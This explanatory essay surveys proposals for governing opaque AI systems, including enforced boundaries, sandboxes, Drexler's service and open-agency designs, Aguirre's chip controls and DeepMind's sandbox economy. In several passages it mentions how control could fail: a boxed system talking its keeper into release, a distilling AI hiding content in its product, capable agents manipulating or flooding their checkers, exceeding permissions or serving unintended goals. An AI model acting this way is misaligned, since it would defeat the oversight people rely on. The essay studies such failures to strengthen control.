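# Can boundaries and modular structure govern AI systems that humans cannot fully understand?

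## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governing an AI system means keeping reliable control over what it does and what its actions affect. The most capable systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can fully explain how those numbers lead to a particular answer. Some researchers want to govern such systems without that explanation, by placing enforced limits around a system and dividing its work among separate parts whose connections people can check. Critics reply that the limits let some things through, that general intelligence may be hard to divide into parts, and that parts that behave well alone can behave badly together.

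### The Riemann proof

People already rely on AI results that they cannot follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes it as the claim that the number of primes up to n stays close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) probability of being prime, with an error that never grows much faster than the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, this rule predicts about 78,630 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the error is roughly 130, compared with a square root of 1,000.

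The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Alpöge published no readable paper, and a written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *Post-Comprehensible AI* (VandeHei, 2026) points out that no one, including Alpöge, fully understands how the argument works. Yet the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

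What could justify that confidence, if nobody had understood the proof? The communities relied on four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so everyone knew what the code had to prove.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
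4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, went through the exported proof. They worked on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

The confidence therefore depends on humans understanding a short statement and some fairly small programs. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small trusted part, has verified it. How Claude found the argument does not affect the outcome.

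A human still has to read the statement carefully. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The Lean version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also looked at the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

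Mathematics also suits this sort of reliance unusually well, because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want and nothing outside the computer changes while the checkers run. A hospital that lets an AI system order its drugs has neither advantage.

Some philosophers think this reliance is a mistake even in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has traditionally given mathematicians a reason for belief that they could, in principle, check without trusting anyone else. A proof can do that only if people can grasp and share it. This is a good objection to treating the mathematical work as finished, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas. The objection is weaker for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

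Decisions about people raise a harder problem. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that even a decision based on the best possible statistics is unjust when nobody can give the reasons for it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. He grants that human institutions have always been opaque too, but a person can question a human judgement and sometimes overturn it on appeal. If he is right, a parole board could have perfect control of an AI system and still owe the prisoner reasons for the decision, a way to challenge it and someone who takes responsibility for it. Boundaries and modular structure are mainly ways to control a system, and control does not supply these things.

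### Three things that people call incomprehensible

Writers use "incomprehensible" for a model's internal workings, for the reasoning behind a single result, and for the combined behaviour of many systems. People may understand one of these without understanding the others.

An *opaque system*, in the sense that matters for governance, is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow even with full access to it. Secrecy alone does not make a system opaque in this sense. When a bank's software refuses someone a credit card, the applicant usually cannot find out why, but if the software uses a simple points table, seeing the table would explain the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes the applicant's position from that of the programmers, who may not know which patterns in the data a trained network has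 used. It also describes a possible "deep" opacity that nobody could remove even in principle.

Whether people can understand a system also depends on how much time they have. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity", which a post on the blog Crooked Timber paraphrases as the inability of a responsible person to survey the steps of a process in a timely manner. An engineer who would need decades to trace a decision cannot help a court that sits next week. According to the post, opacity is not peculiar to AI, since physicists have long used simulations that they could not follow in practice, and human minds are often opaque to one another. For example, a friend can dependably recognise a face in a crowd, though neither the friend nor anyone else can list the steps.

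Understanding the reasoning behind one result is different from understanding the model that produced it. Each line of the Riemann proof follows exact rules and could be read by a trained person, but the whole proof is too long to follow. Proofs like this can become understandable later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker, related hypothesis. Their work made the argument intelligible, but the model that found it remained as opaque as before.

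A readable argument can also be unsound. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page draft proof by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

People can understand every member of a group and still not understand how the group behaves. Each driver in a motorway jam can explain why they braked, but none of them may be able to say what caused the jam. The same may be true of groups of AI *agents*, systems that take actions over many steps to complete a task. Someone who fully understood each agent would still have to work out what happens when hundreds of them respond to one another.

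VandeHei's phrase "post-comprehensible AI" does not distinguish between these, and it also covers ordinary specialisation. Most people cannot follow a human biologist's paper on protein structure, but other biologists can. VandeHei's examples show that by December 2026 AI systems were settling famous open problems in mathematics, arranging billions of transistors on chips in ways that veteran engineers struggle to explain, and designing proteins that do not occur in nature. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 mathematics papers.

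### Transparency, boundaries and parts

*Full transparency* means having an account of a system that is true to all its behaviour and that a person can understand. A bicycle comes close, since anyone who looks at the chain can see how the pedals drive the wheel. An account can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. A complete list of a neural network's numbers is true to everything the network does, but it is no use to a reader. "It predicts the next word" is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything. Mathematical results show that there are limits to how accurate a short account of a complex system can be.

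*Partial transparency* is reliable knowledge of some chosen facts about a system, such as what it plans to do next. Similarly, a driver can tell from the fuel gauge how much fuel is left without knowing how the engine works. The knowledge is useful only if it is reliable. A gauge stuck at half full is more dangerous than no gauge, because the driver may trust it and run out of fuel.

A *boundary* is an enforced limit on what a system may know, receive, use, do or affect. A parent who gives a teenager a prepaid card with £20 on it has set a boundary, whereas asking the teenager to spend no more than £20 is only a request. The card limits spending even if the parent has no insight into the teenager's intentions. Similarly, a restriction enforced by the computer that runs a model is a boundary, while an instruction in the model's prompt is a request.

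A *component*, or module, is a part with its own function that affects other parts only through declared connections, called *interfaces*. An electric heater is a component of a household, and its plug and socket form the interface, so the owner can replace the heater without rewiring the house. In the Riemann case, the kernel was a component, and the export file was the interface between Alpöge's code and the outside checkers.

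*Composition* means joining components into a larger system, and *emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole that no component shows when examined alone. Suppose a family puts a heater and an air conditioner in the same room. The heater runs whenever the temperature is below 22 degrees, and the air conditioner runs whenever it is above 20. Each passes every test in the shop, but at 21 degrees both run, and they can go on doing so all day. They have no declared connection but affect each other through the air, so an engineer who inspected only the plugs and sockets would miss the interaction.

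### Bounding a system and dividing it

Proposals for governing opaque systems often combine a boundary around the whole with a division inside it. Either can exist without the other.

Buzzard describes a simple boundary in the Xena post. Anthropic had asked him to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Before compiling the code, he put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The sandbox would have worked equally well whether the code was tidy or tangled, but it did not check whether the proof was right.

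An office might give each department its own job and have departments pass work to each other on standard forms, while every employee carries a company credit card with no limit. The division into departments helps a manager find out which one made a mistake, but it doesn't cap what the office can spend.

The two ideas overlap, because a strictly enforced interface is a small boundary around one component. This may be why discussions so easily shift from one to the other. But limiting each part does not put the same limit on the whole. Ten departments with a cap of £1,000 each can spend £10,000 between them. They can also produce a bad result while each stays within its cap, as the heater and the air conditioner do. Unlike a boundary, which fails when something crosses it, a division can fail while each part keeps to its declared role.

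### What evidence could settle

Whether people can govern AI systems that they do not fully understand is too broad a question to test directly. It contains three narrower ones on which evidence exists:

1. Can people reach a full understanding of an advanced AI system? If they can, boundaries and modular structure are a stopgap, or a second line of defence. If they cannot, control has to come from those methods and from partial transparency.
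2. Do enforced limits hold, including against a capable system that is looking for a way round them?
3. Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, even if a sandbox never leaks, the answers that its owner deliberately lets out could still do damage.

The evidence comes from proofs, experiments, incident reports and records of use, and checking Lean proofs illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of all four. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases no tester would think of, but it cannot establish the assumptions themselves. Two of the checkers in the Riemann case have been formally proved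 never to accept a false proof, but that guarantee is relative to set theory and covers only the checkers' logic, not faults in the chip that runs them.

Researchers can isolate a cause in an experiment by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but the result directly applies only to the models and conditions they tested. Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked. A test in which researchers do ask would measure whether an agent can exploit such a bug, but not how often it would try unasked.

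One well-documented incident is enough to refute the claim that a failure cannot happen. For example, the bugs found in Lean's kernel during 2026 refuted the idea that a small trusted component must be free of errors. Incident reports provide little evidence of how often failures happen, because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong. The organisation that writes a report may also have an interest in how it presents the incident.

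A record of use does supply a failure frequency, but it is often weaker evidence than it appears. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has so far needed a retraction, while several without one have. Excluding the 38 or so OpenAI theorems whose code omits the main result leaves about 250. If these were independent trials with no failures, the rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would still allow a true failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because people have not yet run all of Buzzard's tests on many of these theorems, and errors that nobody has looked for don't lead to retractions.

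A system with a good record can also face new conditions. Breitner writes that for many years Lean's users saw very few serious bugs in the kernel or the outside checkers. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of discoveries followed.

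## Proposals to limit what an opaque system knows, receives and does

Buzzard's sandbox protected one computer from one batch of code. Some researchers propose applying limits far more widely, so that people could use opaque systems in clinics, factories and engineering offices without following how those systems reach their answers. Four of these proposals are detailed enough to assess. Each requires people to know certain other things about the system instead, and these are sometimes as hard to find out as its reasoning.

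### Envelopes

In robotics, an *envelope* is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extends the word to any surroundings that people have arranged to suit a machine. *Enveloping the World* (Floridi, 2013) gives the dishwasher as one example. The dishwasher's envelope is its built-in waterproof box, which makes the job so simple that the machine inside needs almost no intelligence.

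The alternative would be a humanoid robot standing at the sink. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) describes how such a robot would keep encountering unfamiliar objects and might scour a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or wash a tablet computer it mistook for a plate. Its task would also be vague, because "wash the dishes" may or may not include looking for cups around the house and sweeping up broken glass.

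Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, whereas Robbins uses them to decide when an opaque machine is acceptable. He thinks people need to know five things about it:

1. its training data, the examples from which it learned
2. its inputs, the information that reaches it
3. its function, the job it is there to do
4. its outputs, everything it is able to do
5. its boundaries, by which Robbins means the range of situations it can meet.

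A program that classifies moles passes this test easily. It receives a photograph and answers "malignant" or "not malignant". Nobody can say why it flagged a particular mole, but Robbins sees no problem with that if it does better than dermatologists. The training data still matters, because developers trained programs of this kind mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and the programs do worse on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program on its own patients first, or use it only where it works.

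A system with harmless outputs can safely receive unlimited inputs. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only produce legal moves, so it would be safe even if it received security-camera footage from all over the world. Closed surroundings can make dangerous outputs acceptable, as with a robot that has spinning blades and unknown inputs but stays inside the sealed arena of a robot-fighting show. A driverless car on an ordinary road has neither harmless outputs nor closed surroundings. A shuttle that never leaves an airport is much easier to envelop than a school bus on snowy country lanes.

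Robbins also considers a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator whether the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. A correct alarm may save a life, and a false one may send out an ambulance unnecessarily. He argues that if the program misses an arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. This seems to overlook that an operator who has come to rely on the alarm may listen less carefully when it stays silent. We therefore can't know the effects of a machine's outputs without knowing how people react to them.

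A general-purpose model has no fixed function, so it may not be possible to put an envelope around it. Robbins says his requirements would exclude general AI, since it would take unlimited inputs and perform many different tasks. In 2019 he could set the problem aside as a distraction, comparing it to the ethics of eating unicorn meat. That answer no longer works, because people now use the same model to prove theorems, draft contracts and get advice about a rash.

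A better answer is to envelop a particular use of the model. A clinic could connect a general-purpose model to software that accepts only a photograph of a mole and passes on only one of two answers. This fixes the function and the outputs, but the clinic would still know little about the training data, which AI companies seldom publish in full. The approach also works only for narrow jobs. An assistant that can read any email and operate any program would lose much of its usefulness if it were restricted this way.

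Robbins gives an early example from 2018, when one such assistant, the Amazon Echo, a speaker that obeys spoken commands, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as a series of commands. The couple could not have prevented this by being careful, because they could not know which sounds the device would treat as commands.

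Both philosophers recognise that an envelope can itself do harm. To envelop driverless cars fully, a city would have to ban cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers from the roads, and fit every sign and lane marking with a transmitter. People who could not afford a new car might be left with crumbling roads while money went to the enveloped roads. Floridi asks whether technologies will "force us to adjust to them". Robbins replies that people should work out what envelope a machine needs before they release it, and reject the machine if the envelope is not worth having. But the cyclists may have no say in that decision. This is less of a problem when the envelope is inside one organisation, as with the opaque models that a Danish government agency uses.

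### Why simpler surroundings help

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, helps explain why envelopes work. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game. One player, D (for disturbance), chooses a row of the table below. The other, R (for regulator), sees the choice and then picks a column. R wants the outcome to be *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
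|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win here, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could only play α, D's three moves would lead to three different outcomes, and R could do nothing about it. Ashby proves a general rule for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If D has r possible moves and R has c, the number of different outcomes cannot be less than r/c. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, where V stands for the variety of the outcomes (O), the disturbances (D) and the responses (R), the rule becomes

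V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Ashby calls this the *law of requisite variety*. His example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and focus. The camera must have at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out equally sharp and equally dark.

People can reduce bad outcomes by adding responses or removing disturbances. Ashby notes that when the regulator's capacity is fixed and lower standards are unacceptable, the only hope is that the disturbances vary less than they first appeared to. An envelope reduces that variety. If people shut out six of the nine disturbances, the same three responses may be enough to produce the one outcome they want. This also applies to human supervisors. A supervisor who can only approve, reject or switch off has three responses, however many things the machine can do.

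Many people state the law too strongly, as a rule that a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* corrects this by adding a term K for buffering, meaning disturbances that the surroundings absorb without any action from the regulator:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

A bacterium, for instance, can only move randomly, faster or slower, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings.

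Boundaries rely heavily on K. A locked door keeps out different kinds of intruder without anyone having to tell them apart. A good boundary can therefore hold against behaviour that nobody predicted. But the law only sets a minimum, so a supervisor with enough responses may still choose the wrong one. An intruder may also find an unlocked window, which adds a disturbance that the table did not list.

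### A powerful learner that knows almost nothing

Limiting a system's surroundings may not be enough if the system is much better than people at solving problems. *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2015), assumes a deliberately difficult situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody can read their contents, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them widely. It also assumes that nobody has yet worked out how to control a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals in the world.

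Drexler would separate the ability to learn from the knowledge that learning produces. Infants show that the two can come apart, since they can learn any human language but are born without a single word. His plan has four steps:

1. *Distillation.* Engineers have an existing AI produce the smallest system that can still learn well when it is given suitable lessons. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how short a system's specification can be.) Vocabulary, history and geography take up space and are easy to teach later, so the shrinking removes them.
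2. *Knowledge metering.* Teachers give each copy of the small system a narrow course whose contents they have audited. One copy might learn the mechanics, heat flow and aerodynamics of very fast aircraft, with no language or politics.
3. *Checkpoint and restart.* Engineers start every task from the same saved state, so a system cannot build up knowledge from one task to the next.
4. *Fixed interfaces.* Tasks go in and answers come out only in a specialised format, such as equations or engineering specifications.

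Engineers can carry out these steps, including discarding a structure, without understanding how the system represents anything. Missing knowledge also restricts what a system can plan. For example, a system that has never learned that ports, officials or money exist cannot plan to bribe a port official.

The system might still infer some of these things. Drexler concedes that inference from one field to another may be "broad and unpredictable". Vocabulary is fairly safe from such inference, because nothing in physics determines the Chinese word for "bridge". An aircraft specification reveals much more, since the seats show roughly how large people are and the cabin pressure shows what air they need. An auditor therefore has to know both what the course contains and what a far more capable reader could deduce from it. Researchers who try to remove knowledge from trained models face a similar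 difficulty.

Restarting also has a drawback, because a system that forgets everything cannot improve with experience. In Drexler's example of an engineering service, a program that chats and sketches with the user passes requests to other programs, which propose designs and test them in simulation. Another program stores the best designs in a catalogue, which serves as a memory that survives every restart. Drexler would store the designs in a compact standard form to leave less room for other information, but someone would still have to check how much could fit.

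The plan also depends on the distilling AI not trying to hide anything in the product. Drexler's remedy is to return to an early checkpoint, from before the system became a problem, and redevelop it from there with distillation along the way. This could work if people know when the system was still harmless, but they may not know that about an opaque system.

Learning and knowledge also seem less clearly separable than they did in 2015. Drexler pointed out that machine learning already kept them apart, since a short program became a large store of opaque numbers only after training. But today's language models get much of their skill at learning new tasks from the same broad training that supplies their facts. Removing most of the facts would probably remove some of that skill too, though how much is uncertain.

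Drexler does not think these techniques can ensure safety by themselves. Narrow specialists are useful mainly in combination, and a combination could have broad and dangerous abilities that no single specialist has. His later work deals with how to organise such combinations.

### Rebuilding part of the world

Discussions of AI risk often involve an "AI box", a sealed computer from which a dangerous system can exchange only text with a human. The usual objection is that a clever system could talk the human into letting it out. A more recent proposal comes from *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In this proposal, the box instead mainly protects the machine from the confusion of the human world.

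Digital chips already work like this. The voltage in a wire can take many values, but engineers design components that push it towards one of two extremes, which they treat as one and zero. Programmers can then reason exactly about ones and zeros and ignore the voltage, except in rare accidents such as a cosmic ray striking the chip.

A *region of legibility* would offer the same convenience on a larger scale. To build one, designers would:

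1. choose a part of the economy in which machines can make all the decisions
2. design the place and the machines together, so that the machines can reason about it as cheaply as possible
3. state precisely what the region promises to the outside world.

Suppose the region is a factory that makes kettles. There are no workers on the floor, so the machines don't need to understand speech or avoid bumping into anyone. They move along marked tracks and may not need cameras. Their software can be in a language that no human reads, and it can keep rewriting itself, provided that each new version comes with a proof that the factory will still meet its guarantees.

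People would then have to write only the outer specification, which covers what the factory makes and what it must not do. A single proof would connect this specification, layer by layer, to a description of the hardware. If two layers were designed with conflicting assumptions about each other, the proof would fail and the designers would find out. Mistakes could still get through only in what people asked for or in what they assumed about the hardware and the physical world. The outer specification might even get simpler as the factory grew, because it is easier to say what a working kettle does than to specify every part in it.

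The proposal acknowledges that the outer specification would be hard to write. It would have to describe the kettles mathematically and also cover everything else people care about, such as toxic fumes escaping through the walls. Specifications can be wrong even in mathematics, as with the faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians at least agree on what that theorem means, but a factory's neighbours may disagree about what counts as a nuisance. If the designers forget to mention noise, the factory could be proven to meet its specification and still be loud enough to keep the town awake.

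Physical events can also make a proof's assumptions false, even though the proof itself is still correct. A motor may catch fire when the software switches it on, or a saboteur may heat a chip with a hair dryer until it makes errors. A serious attack could expose the machines to the full complexity of the world again, where opaque learned methods may work better than proofs.

The approach therefore requires detailed knowledge of physics and of what people want, but not of how the machines reason. This suits a kettle factory, where most of what matters is measurable and happens inside the walls. It would be much less suitable for a school or a hospital ward, where most of the work is dealing with people.

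### Keeping three abilities apart

Some systems may be too dangerous to build, whatever surroundings they work in. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) identifies them by three properties, which are autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He wants governments to prevent companies from building systems with high levels of all three, at least until people know how to build them safely.

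In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. For example, a program that bids in auctions acts by itself but can do little else. A small language model covers many subjects but is neither very capable nor autonomous, while AlphaGo is brilliant at one game. Aguirre thinks such tools can still be dangerous, but in the way a chainsaw is rather than a pet tiger. He expects systems with two of the properties to need major efforts to manage.

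In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Aguirre proposes that governments enforce such limits mainly through the specialised chips that train and run large models, so they would not need to understand the systems themselves. These chips are easier to control than software because they are expensive and few companies can make them, while software can be readily copied and sent abroad. Manufacturers could build controls into the chips, much as phone makers let owners lock a stolen phone. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips or run a model no faster than a set speed. It could also stop after a certain amount of computation unless a regulator renewed its licence, so the regulator could switch off a model by not renewing it.

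Aguirre would combine these controls with legal caps on computation and with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody was careless. The liability would apply to systems that combine all three properties, and developers of more limited systems could be exempt. This would give companies a reason to choose tools even where the caps did not restrict them.

Where a tool does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For example, if a company claims that its agent exceeds its permissions in at most one task out of 10,000, testing alone would have to cover about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure to support that figure, by the rule of three. Even if the figure is right, an agent that does a million tasks a day could exceed its permissions 100 times a day. Aguirre hopes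 that mathematical proofs can eventually do better than tests, for instance by showing that a human can always shut a system down. He acknowledges that such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties.

Autonomy is hard to keep out of a general and capable model, because a developer can write a program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out its answers. This adds a good deal of autonomy without any training. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, though AI companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent". Agents have since become ordinary products, and the limit on autonomy now looks like the hardest of the three to keep.

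Tools can also be combined into a system that no longer resembles a tool. Aguirre recommends joining several components, some of them opaque, into a highly general and highly capable system. He argues that this is acceptable because people could monitor how the components work together and would keep control of the important decisions. The combined system would have two of the three properties, and its safety would depend on people continuing to make those decisions even when letting the system make them is quicker and cheaper.

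Regulators would also need to know how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A chip can count calculations, but the count is only a rough guide to ability, because better methods get more out of the same amount of computation. Regulators could test the system instead, but it may be able to do more than it did in the test. Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage even Tool AI is "a clear...maybe". He thinks they probably can if the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but companies have already built much more powerful ones.

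## Proposals to divide the work among many components

Drexler warned in 2015 that safe components could be dangerous in combination. His later work is about how to organise components so that people can direct a large project without following how any component reaches its results.

### AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of *services* rather than as a single mind with its own goals. A service performs a *bounded task*, one with a stated result and fixed limits on time and resources. For example, the task of translating a letter ends when the translated text is delivered. Acquiring money or preventing a shutdown would not improve the translation, so the task does not favour a system that does these things.

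Together, such services could eventually do anything people want done, which is why he calls the whole *comprehensive AI services*. They would include services that develop new services. If a vet wanted a program that reads X-rays of horses and none existed, other services would interpret the request, ask the vet to clarify it, suggest a design, build and test the program, and monitor it in use. The finished program would not contain the machinery for redesigning itself, so the version the vet uses would be the same as the one that passed the tests.

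Drexler's 2015 plan kept systems ignorant of most of the world. By 2019 he thought that wide knowledge could be safe in a system with a narrow task, such as a translator, which does better if it knows some medicine, law and engineering. He also argued that stronger optimisation would help. If developers reward a translation system for good translations and for using little computing power, any computation it does for another purpose lowers its reward. This works when developers can measure what they care about, but it works less well for a sales system, whose job is to influence people and which may score highest by selling them things they can't afford.

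Drexler accepts that the components may stay opaque. Engineers still control much about them from outside, including how much computing power they get, which other components they can contact and whether they can change after testing. Someone can therefore know that the translator cannot send an email, even if they don't know why it chose a particular word.

### How an open agency would plan a factory

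In 2023 Drexler proposed a more specific version of this arrangement, which he calls an *open agency*. It divides forming goals, planning and acting among separate roles, much as a large company does. He contrasts it with the *unitary agent* of many AI risk scenarios, a single system that forms its own goals and plans, possibly where nobody can read them, and acts on them.

Suppose a company wants to build a factory that makes bicycle tyres. The work could go like this:

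1. *Goal.* The directors state what they want, including a budget of £40 million and an opening date.
2. *Proposals.* Several models draft competing plans. One puts the factory beside a port, and another puts it on cheap land near a motorway.
3. *Criticism.* Other models look for faults. One finds that the port site floods, and another finds that the cheap site is upwind of a school.
4. *Choice.* The directors compare the plans, with advice from models that explain the trade-offs, and pick one.
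5. *Action.* Separate agents each carry out a bounded step. For example, one may spend up to £2 million on steel before 1 March.
6. *Reporting.* The agents report what they did, other systems compare the reports with bank records and deliveries, and the directors revise the plan if necessary.

Nobody has to know how a model chose the port site. But the agent that buys the steel has to be able to act on the plan, so the plan must exist in some form outside the model that wrote it. People can then read it, and they can reject any plan that comes with a poor explanation. If the directors change their minds, they give the planning models a different goal.

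The open agency divides roles but does not require weak components. One very capable model could fill every role, in separate copies with different instructions and permissions. The copy that buys steel may be able to design the whole factory, but it can't spend more than £2 million as long as the bank enforces that cap.

The model suits projects that take weeks or months. A driverless car has to brake too quickly for a panel of critics to review the decision first, and Drexler thinks a single agent may be fine for narrow, fast jobs like driving.

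The directors' choice also controls less than it seems to. Picking one plan out of 16 conveys four bits of information, because 16 = 2⁴. Picking one out of four billion would convey only about 32 bits, or roughly four letters of text, and a factory plan runs to many thousands of letters. The models determine nearly everything else. If the directors instead read 16 plans in pairs, picking one from each pair, and the models revise their work after each choice, the eight choices convey eight bits. A written comment such as "keep the lorries away from the school" conveys far more. Much of the directors' control therefore has to come from setting the goal and sending plans back with comments.

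### Networks that nobody designed

An open agency has a designer. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what could happen without one. They argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first appear as a network of agents, none of which has this ability alone. They call such a network a *patchwork AGI*.

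One example is a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and sends a second agent to search for news and official filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. None of the four has all the skills the report requires.

Businesses could move in this direction to save money, because they rarely need the most expensive model for a routine job. Common communication standards also make it easier for one agent to find another that has a skill it lacks. A network could then become generally capable without anyone noticing, since developers mostly test single systems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging unusually large amounts of information.

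The case for a patchwork has weakened since the paper appeared. It rests partly on the uneven abilities of single models, most of which could not then handle software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since, so general ability may well appear in one of them first. The paper's ideas for governing networks would still be useful, because very capable models also instruct and trade with each other.

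The main idea is a *sandbox economy*, a market for agents that is separate from the open internet, the banking system and critical infrastructure. Complete separation would make the market nearly useless, since an agent that books flights has to reach an airline. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a *permeable* sandbox, whose designers define, monitor and control every channel in or out. But any channel that carries useful work could also carry something harmful. They call this the leakage problem and do not claim to have solved it. They propose that people check important actions in advance, but expect that a capable system could manipulate the checkers or produce more work than the checkers can read.

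For example, before the agent that buys steel for the tyre factory could trade, it would need an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner who is answerable for it. It would register as a buyer, and the market would give it only the access buyers need. For important jobs it would leave a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. A log that nobody can alter would record its decisions, so investigators could trace a bad outcome back through a chain of agents. If the agent broke trust, the market would block it from further work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if it suddenly sped up.

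Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent repetition, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate, so the market would set a high fee for adding that text.

Deposits and logs work no matter how an agent reasons, so they suit opaque systems. Deciding whether an agent has done a complex job properly is harder. The judges would often be AI systems too, and someone could deceive them. Careful agents may also cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but buyers have little reason to pay for a certificate unless the tests behind it are good.

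The market is only one of four layers of protection, alongside safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The standards require each agent to be *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what people intend, and they draw on interpretability research to check this. The market would therefore supplement the work of understanding and aligning individual systems, not replace it. The layers also need to fail for different reasons, because one trick may fool the buyer, the judge and the monitor if they all run on the same model.

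### Work that may not divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that most difficult work can be divided as neatly as a building project. He gives the essay itself as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he drew from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could form that understanding and then hand it to another to do the writing.

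Ngo allows that a general AI may have parts. The brain has lobes too, but they aren't separate services, and having them doesn't guarantee that people are safe. He expects a system that learns its own internal divisions to outperform one whose divisions people specify, or even understand, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. In 2019, training a whole system at once was already beating hand-made designs on fairly simple tasks. Many jobs also draw on the same abilities, so building one system with those abilities takes fewer resources than building them again for each service.

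The open agency avoids part of this objection because it lets a single model understand Drexler and write the essay, and separates only the fact-checking and the decision to publish. Human organisations already divide work this way, partly so that they can hold someone responsible. The drawback is that one component may now be extremely capable.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that splitting AI into services will fail in one of two ways. Either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and can't do anything important, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain "a whole alignment problem". In the tyre factory, that service would probably be the planner, because inventing better ways to make tyres requires understanding a great deal about the world. If training has given the planner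 a goal that nobody intended, it could write plans that serve that goal.

Drexler replies that he never assumed the components would be limited or trustworthy, because other components are there to check them. In mathematics such checking can be enough, as with the Riemann proof. But there is nothing like Lean's kernel for checking a factory plan. Critics can find out whether a site floods, but they can't work out every effect a new rubber compound will have over the next 30 years.

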